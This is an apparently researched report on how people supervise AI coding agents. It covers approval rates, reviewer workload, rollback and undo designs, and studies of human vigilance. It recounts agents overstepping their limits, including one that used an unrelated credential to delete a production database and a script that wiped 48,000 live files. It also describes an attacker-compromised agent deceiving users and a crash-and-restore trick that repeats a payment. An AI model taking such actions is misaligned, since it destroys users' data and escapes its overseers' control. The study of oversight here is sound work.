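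Waymo's remedies include reducing the number of requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment, when it was being especially cautious, and is now adapting the rule to the size of the fleet. Staff can now mark an area as being without power so that the cars there send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights triggers an alert.

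### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how much people supervise agents in everyday use. It draws on interactive sessions in Claude Code, which the company can follow from start to finish, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which customers connect their own agents to Claude. Each API call appears separately in the data, so the researchers could not reconstruct whole tasks. Privacy restrictions also kept them from reading the material themselves, so Claude classified it.

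The study measured *turns* in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from just under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell somewhat.

With 45-second turns and 33-second checks, the fan-out is 2.4. With 45-minute turns and the same checks, it would be 83, but nobody can check 45 minutes of work in 33 seconds. If the check takes ten minutes, the fan-out is 5.5. Longer turns therefore increase a person's capacity only if checking time grows more slowly than turn length.

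Users approved fewer individual actions as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

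This is plausible, but the study doesn't show that the new strategy is as safe. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons listed was to prevent a dangerous action. An interruption only helps if the person is quicker than the agent, which is unlikely when the harmful step is a single command.

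The API data show a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence anyway.

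Newer figures suggest that agents are running longer and that people are using several at once. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. One engineer, Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four sessions open in parallel. Zhou also started an agent at 10 pm that worked until 5 am and produced three proposed code changes. These are a vendor's examples of satisfied customers, so three or four sessions may not be typical.

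Much of the appeal is the time saved. A later study by Anthropic, covering about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, found that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week. If an agent asked for 50 approvals an hour and the user spent 33 seconds on each, approvals would take nine of those 20 hours. Increasing the time an agent runs between such reviews from one minute to nine would raise the fan-out from about 3 to 17. But the person can supervise more agents because a second model now answers most of the requests, so the model's miss rate is the one that matters for those actions.

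### Reviewing only the irreversible actions

A person might only need to review actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer, which would ease the capacity problem. In the February study, Claude judged only 0.8% of the API tool calls to be irreversible, or 80 out of every 10,000. At 33 seconds each, a person could review those 80 in 44 minutes, compared with 92 hours for all 10,000.

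Some users already work roughly like this. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and manually checks each tool call. The manager of the platform engineers at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

The capacity this restores depends first on the kind of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and most mistakes in a code file are easy to undo. The sample also gives extra weight to tasks with many steps, because the researchers drew individual calls rather than whole tasks. An agent that answers customers' emails may end every task with an irreversible action. If one call in ten is irreversible, the reviewer has to check 1,000 of 10,000 calls, which takes about nine hours.

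Something also has to pick out the irreversible actions before the agent carries them out. Claude produced the 0.8% figure by reading calls after the fact, often without information on whether an action was real or part of a test. If the selection misses an irreversible action, the reviewer never sees it. Mistakenly flagging 5% of the reversible calls would add 496 requests to the 80 and raise the review time from 44 minutes to over five hours.

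The remaining 80 also need the most thought, and the reviewer hasn't followed the agent's work leading up to them. At five minutes each, they would take nearly seven hours. The other 9,920 also require human work, because somebody has to notice and undo any that go wrong, and those do harm until then.

Finally, the number of agents may grow faster than the number of reviewers. A thousand agents that each make 60 tool calls an hour would produce 480 irreversible actions an hour at the 0.8% rate. Even if each review took only 33 seconds, seven reviewers would have to be on duty at a time to keep utilisation below 70%. Covering the whole week with shifts like Aurora's would take 28 employees.

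## What happens when the environment does not wait for the reviewer?

In the queue calculations, a late answer caused only idle time, because nothing happened until the reviewer decided. This holds only if the agent must ask before acting and the environment does not change while it waits.

Some agents are easy to pause before they act but do damage too fast for anyone to interrupt once they start. Requiring an agent to ask before it deletes a database causes little disruption, because the deletion can wait. Problems arise when a standing permission allows the deletion without review, or when one approval triggers thousands of deletions.

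In other settings, the environment changes while the agent waits. An intruder can keep copying files while a defensive program waits for permission to cut the connection. In the San Francisco power failure, robotaxis waiting for advice added to the congestion. Asking first can itself cause harm, so somebody has to decide in advance what the agent should do until the answer arrives.

### The time budget

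Once a harmful action has begun, a person can prevent lasting harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Step approval avoids this race for the action under review, but not for actions the agent takes without asking for approval, or for anything a single approval triggers.

Suppose a user needs 163 seconds to stop an agent that is doing something wrong: two minutes to notice the problem, 33 seconds to understand it and ten seconds to stop the agent. In two incidents in 2026, coding agents finished their deletions in nine seconds and 103 seconds, sooner than this user could have stopped them. In 2012, staff at a trading firm had 45 minutes, more than 16 times as long as this user needs, and still failed to stop a faulty program before it cost the firm a fortune.

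### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Railway hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

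The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't work. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway one command, which deleted the production volume in nine seconds, and the customer's backups seemed to be gone too.

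Crane mentions no request for approval. Cursor could have held the command back, and Railway could have required confirmation when it received the command, but neither did. The agent wrote afterwards that it should have asked first. This fits Crane's account, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

An approval prompt would probably have helped. The command contained the word "volumeDelete", and a reviewer who expected the agent to fix a login would have had reason to refuse. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, with no mention of production, so a reviewer could have mistaken it for a test volume, as the agent did.

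Watching the agent did not prevent the deletion. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that Crane was at the computer during the nine seconds but understood what had happened only when text messages about failing systems began to arrive. Even an instant reaction would have come too late, because the deletion was a single call.

The data turned out to be recoverable, though Crane didn't know this when writing the post about 30 hours after the deletion. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and these had survived. News reports are unreliable on some details. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes Cursor as Railway's product and dates the deletion to Saturday, whereas Crane's post treats Cursor and Railway as separate companies and dates it to Friday. But Leib also quotes Crane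 and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact.

Most of the delay came before the restoration started, and even a deletion that someone can undo a day later does harm in the meantime. That Saturday, rental companies had customers arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

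### The 48,000 files

The evidence for the September incident is weaker. A developer described it in a Reddit post, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared. Antipov (2026) summarizes the post in detail in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and points out that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

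The developer had asked Claude Code to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing repairs. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the instructions were to leave the originals alone, and ten earlier repair jobs had gone well. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old copy first.

The old copy contained 614 *junctions*, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the developer's working files, and the script followed them. It deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 to the live project. It also destroyed the stored contents in the project's version history, so the developer could still see thousands of file names there but could not restore the files. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

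The script deleted about 470 live files a second for 103 seconds. At that rate, it would have deleted about 15,000 during a single 33-second review. The agent sent the developer a warning that began "Craig, stop and read this", but only after the script had finished.

Neither Antipov nor InternetUA says whether the agent asked before running the script. If it did ask, there was probably one prompt for the whole script, not 55,550. A reviewer would have seen code for clearing out an old copy, which was what the job required. To see the danger, the reviewer would have had to know about the junctions and realise that the script would follow them. A list of the files about to be deleted would have been more useful, because it would have been more than seven times as long as expected.

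### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Computers were trading faster than people could supervise them long before language models existed. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, made unintended stock trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, describes how the failure happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

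Knight's order router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the market. A part of the program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 had a counter that ended the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter elsewhere without retesting the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code.

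When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore ran the old code without its counter. It received 212 parent orders and kept sending child orders for them, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. The router made over four million trades in 154 stocks, around 1,500 a second. The eventual loss averaged about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes, or $5.6 million every 33 seconds.

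Knight's staff could have noticed the problem early. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account collected positions from several sources. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, issued no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

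Staff then tried to intervene but made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued, although they could have cut the connection without finding it first.

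A simple automatic check could have done better. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it, and here the router sent out millions of orders after receiving 212. The account also had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting purchases and short sales together, and at the average rate the program would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

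US rules already required such checks. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to the exchanges and requires controls reasonably designed to do two things before an order reaches the market:

- block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- block erroneous orders, meaning those outside set limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and those that appear to be duplicates.

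The broker's chief executive must also certify the controls every year. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

Under the rule, people choose the limits in advance, when they have time to think, and software applies them whatever is causing the orders. The rule doesn't require a person to review each order, which would be pointless at 1,500 trades a second. An agent that makes purchases or deletes files could have similar limits, which would catch unusual quantities but not a single wrong payment of an ordinary size.

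### When waiting does the damage

Stopping the orders would have cost Knight little, but stopping to wait for approval can be expensive when a program is defending a network. Suppose the program detects a possible intruder copying customer data and asks a person for permission to disconnect the server. If the leak costs $10,000 a minute and the answer takes 6.6 minutes, as it did on average for a reviewer with 100 requests an hour, the wait costs $66,000. But if the alarm is false and the program disconnects the server without asking, the company loses, say, $2,000 a minute in sales.

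Let p be the probability that the alarm is correct, c the cost of the leak per minute and f the cost of the outage per minute. Over a wait of t minutes, staying connected has an expected cost of p × c × t, and disconnecting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × f × t. The waiting time cancels out, so disconnecting first and asking afterwards is better whenever p is greater than f/(c + f), which here is 2,000/12,000, or about 17%.

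This assumes that the reviewer decides correctly and can reconnect the server immediately. Otherwise, an outage can last for hours, as one did at Railway itself in May 2026. The Stack reports that an automated action by Google Cloud cut off Railway's servers and database without warning. The sites of Railway's customers also went down, and restoring service took eight hours.

In the example, a false alarm that took eight hours to reverse would cost $960,000. Disconnecting first would then be worthwhile only if the alarm was at least 94% likely to be correct. Whether a default is safe therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can reverse it. A milder default, such as slowing the suspicious connection or blocking only large transfers, may be better than either extreme.

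A system can also have a default for when the reviewer doesn't answer. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), software can defer an action and, if the deferral expires, reverse the steps the agent has already taken. This suits a half-finished booking but wouldn't suit a half-finished repair to a failing system, where reversing the steps would restore the fault.

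### Ways to buy time

People can't react much faster, so most remedies lengthen the time until the harm becomes irreversible.

A *rate limit* caps how much an agent can do in a given time. The largest possible loss before somebody stops the agent is the limit multiplied by the response time. At ten deletions a second and a response time of 163 seconds, a faulty script could delete 1,630 files. The limit also slows legitimate work, and clearing the 7,332 files of the old mirror would have taken 12 minutes.

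A limit on the total would have been less burdensome in that case. Somebody who knew the size of the mirror could have set the script to pause after 8,000 deletions, and at least 47,550 of the files would have survived. Neither limit would have saved the PocketOS database, because a single call deleted it.

*Delayed deletion* does work for a single call. The system marks the data as deleted but keeps it for a set time, during which anyone with access can restore it. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes that users deleted through its website, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there, so people now have 48 hours to respond instead of nine seconds.

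The delay only helps if somebody notices in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes because its systems failed, but the loss of an archive that people open once a year could easily go unnoticed for two days. The delay also has to cover every route to the data, since an agent may well find a route that isn't covered.

*Staging* holds back actions instead of their effects. Railway's website can collect several changes and show them together before any takes effect, so one review covers all of them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which an agent's external actions stayed in a buffer until software validated them, which reduced irreversible mistakes. An outgoing email could wait ten minutes in the same way, but a stock order usually can't because the price will have moved.

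A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the state at one moment, and its value depends on where it is stored. Crane complains that Railway kept customers' backups in the same volume as the data, where one deletion could remove both. The September developer's version history was likewise in the folder that the script emptied.

File recovery software is a poor substitute for a separate copy. The CyberSec Guru describes another deletion by Claude Code, in which the agent noticed files vanishing and tried to kill its own script, but the script ran for four minutes. By then the drive had physically erased the data. Recovery programs could list the file names, but the contents were all zeros.

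### How an agent undoes its actions

Undoing an agent's work usually combines a snapshot with *compensating actions*, which offset earlier actions that a snapshot can't reverse. Cancelling a booking is one example. The procedure in the Five-Plane architecture runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the software saves a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of the agent's record and its working environment.
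2. The software logs every action that changes something outside the checkpoint, along with a way to offset it.
3. If something goes wrong, the software stops the agent and carries out the compensating actions.
4. It restores the checkpoint, and the agent can try again.

The compensating actions normally run in reverse order. If an agent reserved a meeting room and then invited 20 people to it, the software should withdraw the invitations before canceling the room reservation.

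*POLAR* (2026) describes how STRATUS, a system that repairs faults in computer systems, applies this idea. STRATUS divides a repair into short *transactions*, groups of actions that are either all kept or all undone. It takes a checkpoint before each transaction and keeps a stack of the actions carried out. If the fault's severity score is worse after the transaction than before it, a separate undo agent reverses the actions. This limits the damage from each failed attempt, but only if the score reflects that damage. A repair that restored a website but deleted last year's invoices might not be undone.

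An agent restored to its exact earlier state may make the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the environment and the agent's record together but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a return to an earlier state, but it must give a reason, and it resumes with a lesson about what went wrong.

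Fully undoing an agent's actions is hard. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that deleting an agent's last few turns from its conversation left its changes to local files in place, while restoring a system checkpoint reversed them. Even after a checkpoint is restored, traces can remain on the server that runs the model, because it stores intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice. In an audit across seven families of open models, calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a decision that should have been protected in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Because these were audited cases, this rate doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

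#### Undo can repeat a payment

Restoring a checkpoint can also cause new harm, because the outside world doesn't go back with the agent. *ACRFence* (2026) gives an example with a bank transfer:

1. The software saves a checkpoint, and the agent pays a supplier.
2. The supplier, who controls one of the agent's tools, makes the agent crash after the payment.
3. The software restores the checkpoint, in which the payment hasn't happened yet.
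4. The agent pays again.

Banks guard against accidental repeats by checking each transfer's reference number. A conventional program retrying a transfer would send the same number, and the bank would reject the duplicate. A language model writes the request from scratch and may generate a different number, in which case the bank treats it as a new transfer.

*ACRFence* surveyed 12 frameworks for building agents and found that none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. It lists five reports of tools running again after approval in Claude Code, so one approval can produce two actions. It also lists four reports of an undo in Cursor that reversed the work of unrelated agents as well.

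The remedy is to keep a record that survives the restoration. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that log which external effects have already occurred and send new ones through a queue that discards repeats. It also points out that compensating actions can fail; a hotel may refuse a cancellation, for example.

### What undo cannot reach

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and even rarer for external effects such as payments and deletions. Two common agent tests, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether the agent could have undone a wrong one.

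| Action | Closest thing to an undo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a file | Restoring a snapshot | Other people's later changes disappear |
| Sending an email | Sending a correction | The recipient has read the first one |
| Making a payment | Asking for a refund | Fees, or a payee who refuses |
| Leaking a password | Changing it | Anything an intruder did before the change |
| Leaking customer data | None | The data stays with whoever copied it |
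| Deleting the backups | A further copy elsewhere | Without one, every later deletion is final |

Leaks are easy to overlook because everything on the user's side can look intact, so *Can You Undo It?* (2026) does not count a restored local file as proof that a disclosure has been undone.

Even a successful restoration can leave systems with conflicting records. While PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, its newest customers had no accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

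Some of these problems are predictable. As *Can You Undo It?* explains, *POLAR* works out a sequence of reversing steps before a tool call and rejects the call if it scores too low on reversibility. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services supply this information themselves. Each service would offer an undo command where possible and attach its conditions to every response, such as a time limit or a non-refundable fee. When one service calls others, it would pass on the earliest of their deadlines. If an agent orders a trip with a flight that can be cancelled within 24 hours and a hotel that can be cancelled within two, the user has two hours to notice a mistake and cancel the whole trip.

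## How well do people judge the actions they are shown?

When an agent proposes to upload a customer list, the person asked to approve the upload may be the last safeguard, because a leak can't be undone. In an experiment with 1,053 people, most approved a clearly dangerous command.

### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic published the experiment when it announced that auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, would become the default in Claude Code. The company hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered approval prompts as they came up. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving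 the command did no damage.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
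| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have helped very little. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers caught six, or 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people too. The testers might have caught even fewer if they had seen auto mode's verdicts.

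The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's detection rate didn't change with session length. Suppose again that ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. Reviewers with the testers' average miss rate would let through between eight and nine of them, compared with about one for auto mode.

### How far the result carries over to real work

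The main uncertainty is how the result applies to people who work on their own projects. With 1,053 testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way.

The experiment seems to understate what people can do, because the testers' own work was not at risk. Any database that a command would have deleted was someone else's and probably not real. A developer who has spent three months on a project has more reason to read a deletion command, and also knows which folders matter. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. They also saw one dangerous command among perhaps several dozen prompts in a session, whereas a real user may go weeks without seeing one.

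Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points, not the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts first may have been those who clicked fastest.

The announcement also gives no false alarm rate for the testers, which a full comparison with auto mode would need.

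Anthropic sells the product that replaces the prompts and benefits when agents run for longer, and it also chose what counted as clearly dangerous. This doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but the 89% depends more on the company's choice of commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test built from deliberately ambiguous cases, found that auto mode missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't monitor some file edits.

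Simon Willison, a programmer who has long warned about attacks on coding agents, commented the day after the announcement. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wanted more independent evidence, particularly on planted instructions, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

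Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety software had flagged, from customers who had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users choose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the software flagged in each mode. More false alarms in auto mode would lower its percentage even if it were no safer.

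### Why a high approval rate proves little

People approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts in everyday use. Anthropic's earlier figure, from March, was 93%. The company interprets the high rate as a sign that many users click without looking, which may be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to show it.

An approval rate doesn't show what share of dangerous actions a reviewer misses. Suppose that, of 10,000 prompts, ten are dangerous and 290 are harmless but unhelpful, such as a command that would install the wrong package. A careful reviewer who refuses all 300 has an approval rate of 97% and a miss rate of zero. A careless reviewer might also approve 97% by refusing 300 harmless commands, perhaps because they looked slow, while approving all ten dangerous ones, a miss rate of 100%. The experiment planted dangerous actions because measuring the miss rate requires knowing which actions were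 dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for commands. So they don't approve everything by reflex. But a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants, so an attentive user would reject plans more often than commands anyway.

Standing permissions are better evidence that people don't want to review commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. These rules were nearly always very broad, and the share of users with one was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

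### Other studies of people supervising agents

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other 7, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

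The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked, on average, 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions, for a miss rate of about 40%. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, for a false alarm rate of about 6%. They spent an average of eight seconds on each action.

Several differences could explain why participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. There were only 18 prompts, and they described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Unrequested actions made up 39% of the total, so participants soon had reason to expect more. However, the actions were less clear-cut than a command that wipes a disk. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68% of the unrequested actions. Still, 12 of the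 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Yan's other two groups answered fewer prompts and did not judge better. For one group, a model first approved eight harmless actions, leaving ten prompts, seven of them about unrequested actions. These participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions. The other group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment had ended, and participants saw different prompts depending on their rules, so this comparison is less reliable than the other two.

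Developers report checking some permission requests more carefully than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. About three quarters said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is sensible as long as they can tell at a glance which requests are risky. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

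Developers who review code carefully don't seem to check their agents' actions any more carefully than other developers do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these, 61% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review won't catch a command that copies a password file, because the command leaves no trace in the finished code.

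Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey can't establish cause, and people don't report their own habits reliably, but the results make it doubtful that warning people about the risks will be enough.

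Developers who habitually inspect *diffs* (listings of what has changed in a file) were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data.

A reviewer may also face an agent that misrepresents what it is doing. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had secretly turned against them. Few reported noticing anything odd. Warnings that interrupted the work helped more than a notice at the start, but most people still missed the deception, and technical experts did no better than others. Participants answered questions afterwards about what they had noticed but were not asked to approve actions, so the study doesn't measure what they would have blocked.

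### Why people miss dangerous actions

Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The usual explanation for such misses is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts, but taken at face value, the decline later in the session added just 12 percentage points. Some testers may have arrived with habits from years of clicking through other programs' prompts. Even so, showing them fewer prompts would probably not be enough to make them good reviewers, for several reasons that psychologists have found.

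**Habituation** is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. People learn that a certain kind of dialog box always leads to the same harmless result, and they stop reading the text. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) traces the problem to older software, citing an experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, *Trained to Accept?* (2010). They varied the consent dialog shown to more than 80,000 people installing a privacy tool. People were more inclined to accept the dialog when it resembled a familiar licence agreement, even though they were installing the tool to protect their privacy. Agents' prompts have the same weakness if a request to delete a folder looks just like a request to list it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

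Vigilance also declines when little happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter of them after that. Someone watching an agent work is in a similar position. An approver at least has to press a key for each action, but this is a weak safeguard when they press the same key for hours.

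Even people who are fresh and trying hard are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%, because they had learned that there was usually nothing to find and gave up sooner. If only one action in a thousand is dangerous, an approver has even more reason to expect no danger. As an agent improves, its dangerous actions become rarer, and the remaining ones are therefore probably harder for a person to catch.

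The radiologists who overlooked cancers after a false "normal" result showed **automation bias**. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested for a similar effect by having 50 professional analysts use a coding agent to evaluate a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

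Neither option was wrong, so these analysts were not mistaken to agree, and the agent may have persuaded some of them with good arguments. The experiment shows how strongly an agent's preference can steer an expert without the expert knowing. An approval prompt always reflects such a preference, since the agent has already chosen the action.

The last explanation concerns the job itself. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a theoretical paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes what happens when engineers automate the easy parts of a task and leave a person to supervise the rest. The person must step in when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation. But they gradually lose that skill, because the machine now does the work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge also doubted that the person would notice the problem in time, because even a motivated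 observer can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. By the same reasoning, a developer who leaves database commands to a coding agent will gradually become worse at judging them.

### Redesign the reviewer's job or give it to software?

Mitchell and colleagues build on Bainbridge and argue that using today's agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An approver needs attention, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and knowledge of the work itself, and regular use of the agent weakens all three. The approver checks less and, because most actions turn out well, sees no sign that the checking has become worthless.

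Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Companies often train and evaluate their systems on users' reactions. If a tired user approves whatever sounds confident, a company that treats approval as a sign of success will end up with an agent that writes confident, easily skimmed explanations, even if nobody intends this. Those explanations make the next user even less critical. An agent could also learn which mistakes people tend not to inspect. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and have not measured it in a deployed product.

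They want developers to give the overseer's needs the same weight as the agent's abilities. Some of their remedies change the approval step. For instance, the reviewer could write down a decision before seeing what the agent recommends, or answer a question such as which assumption the approval rests on. They also propose workplace changes, including breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and a rule that nobody reviews an action they would profit from approving.

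Mitchell and colleagues' most testable proposal is to plant known errors, which they call *canaries*, and see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's experiment in effect showed one canary to each of 1,053 people. An employer who used canaries regularly could measure each reviewer's miss rate instead of guessing it from the approval rate. Canaries might also improve detection, because they make dangerous-looking actions less rare. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, adding ten canaries per thousand prompts would make dangerous-looking actions about eleven times as frequent and increase the workload by 1%. Canaries are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could misuse the results to rate staff.

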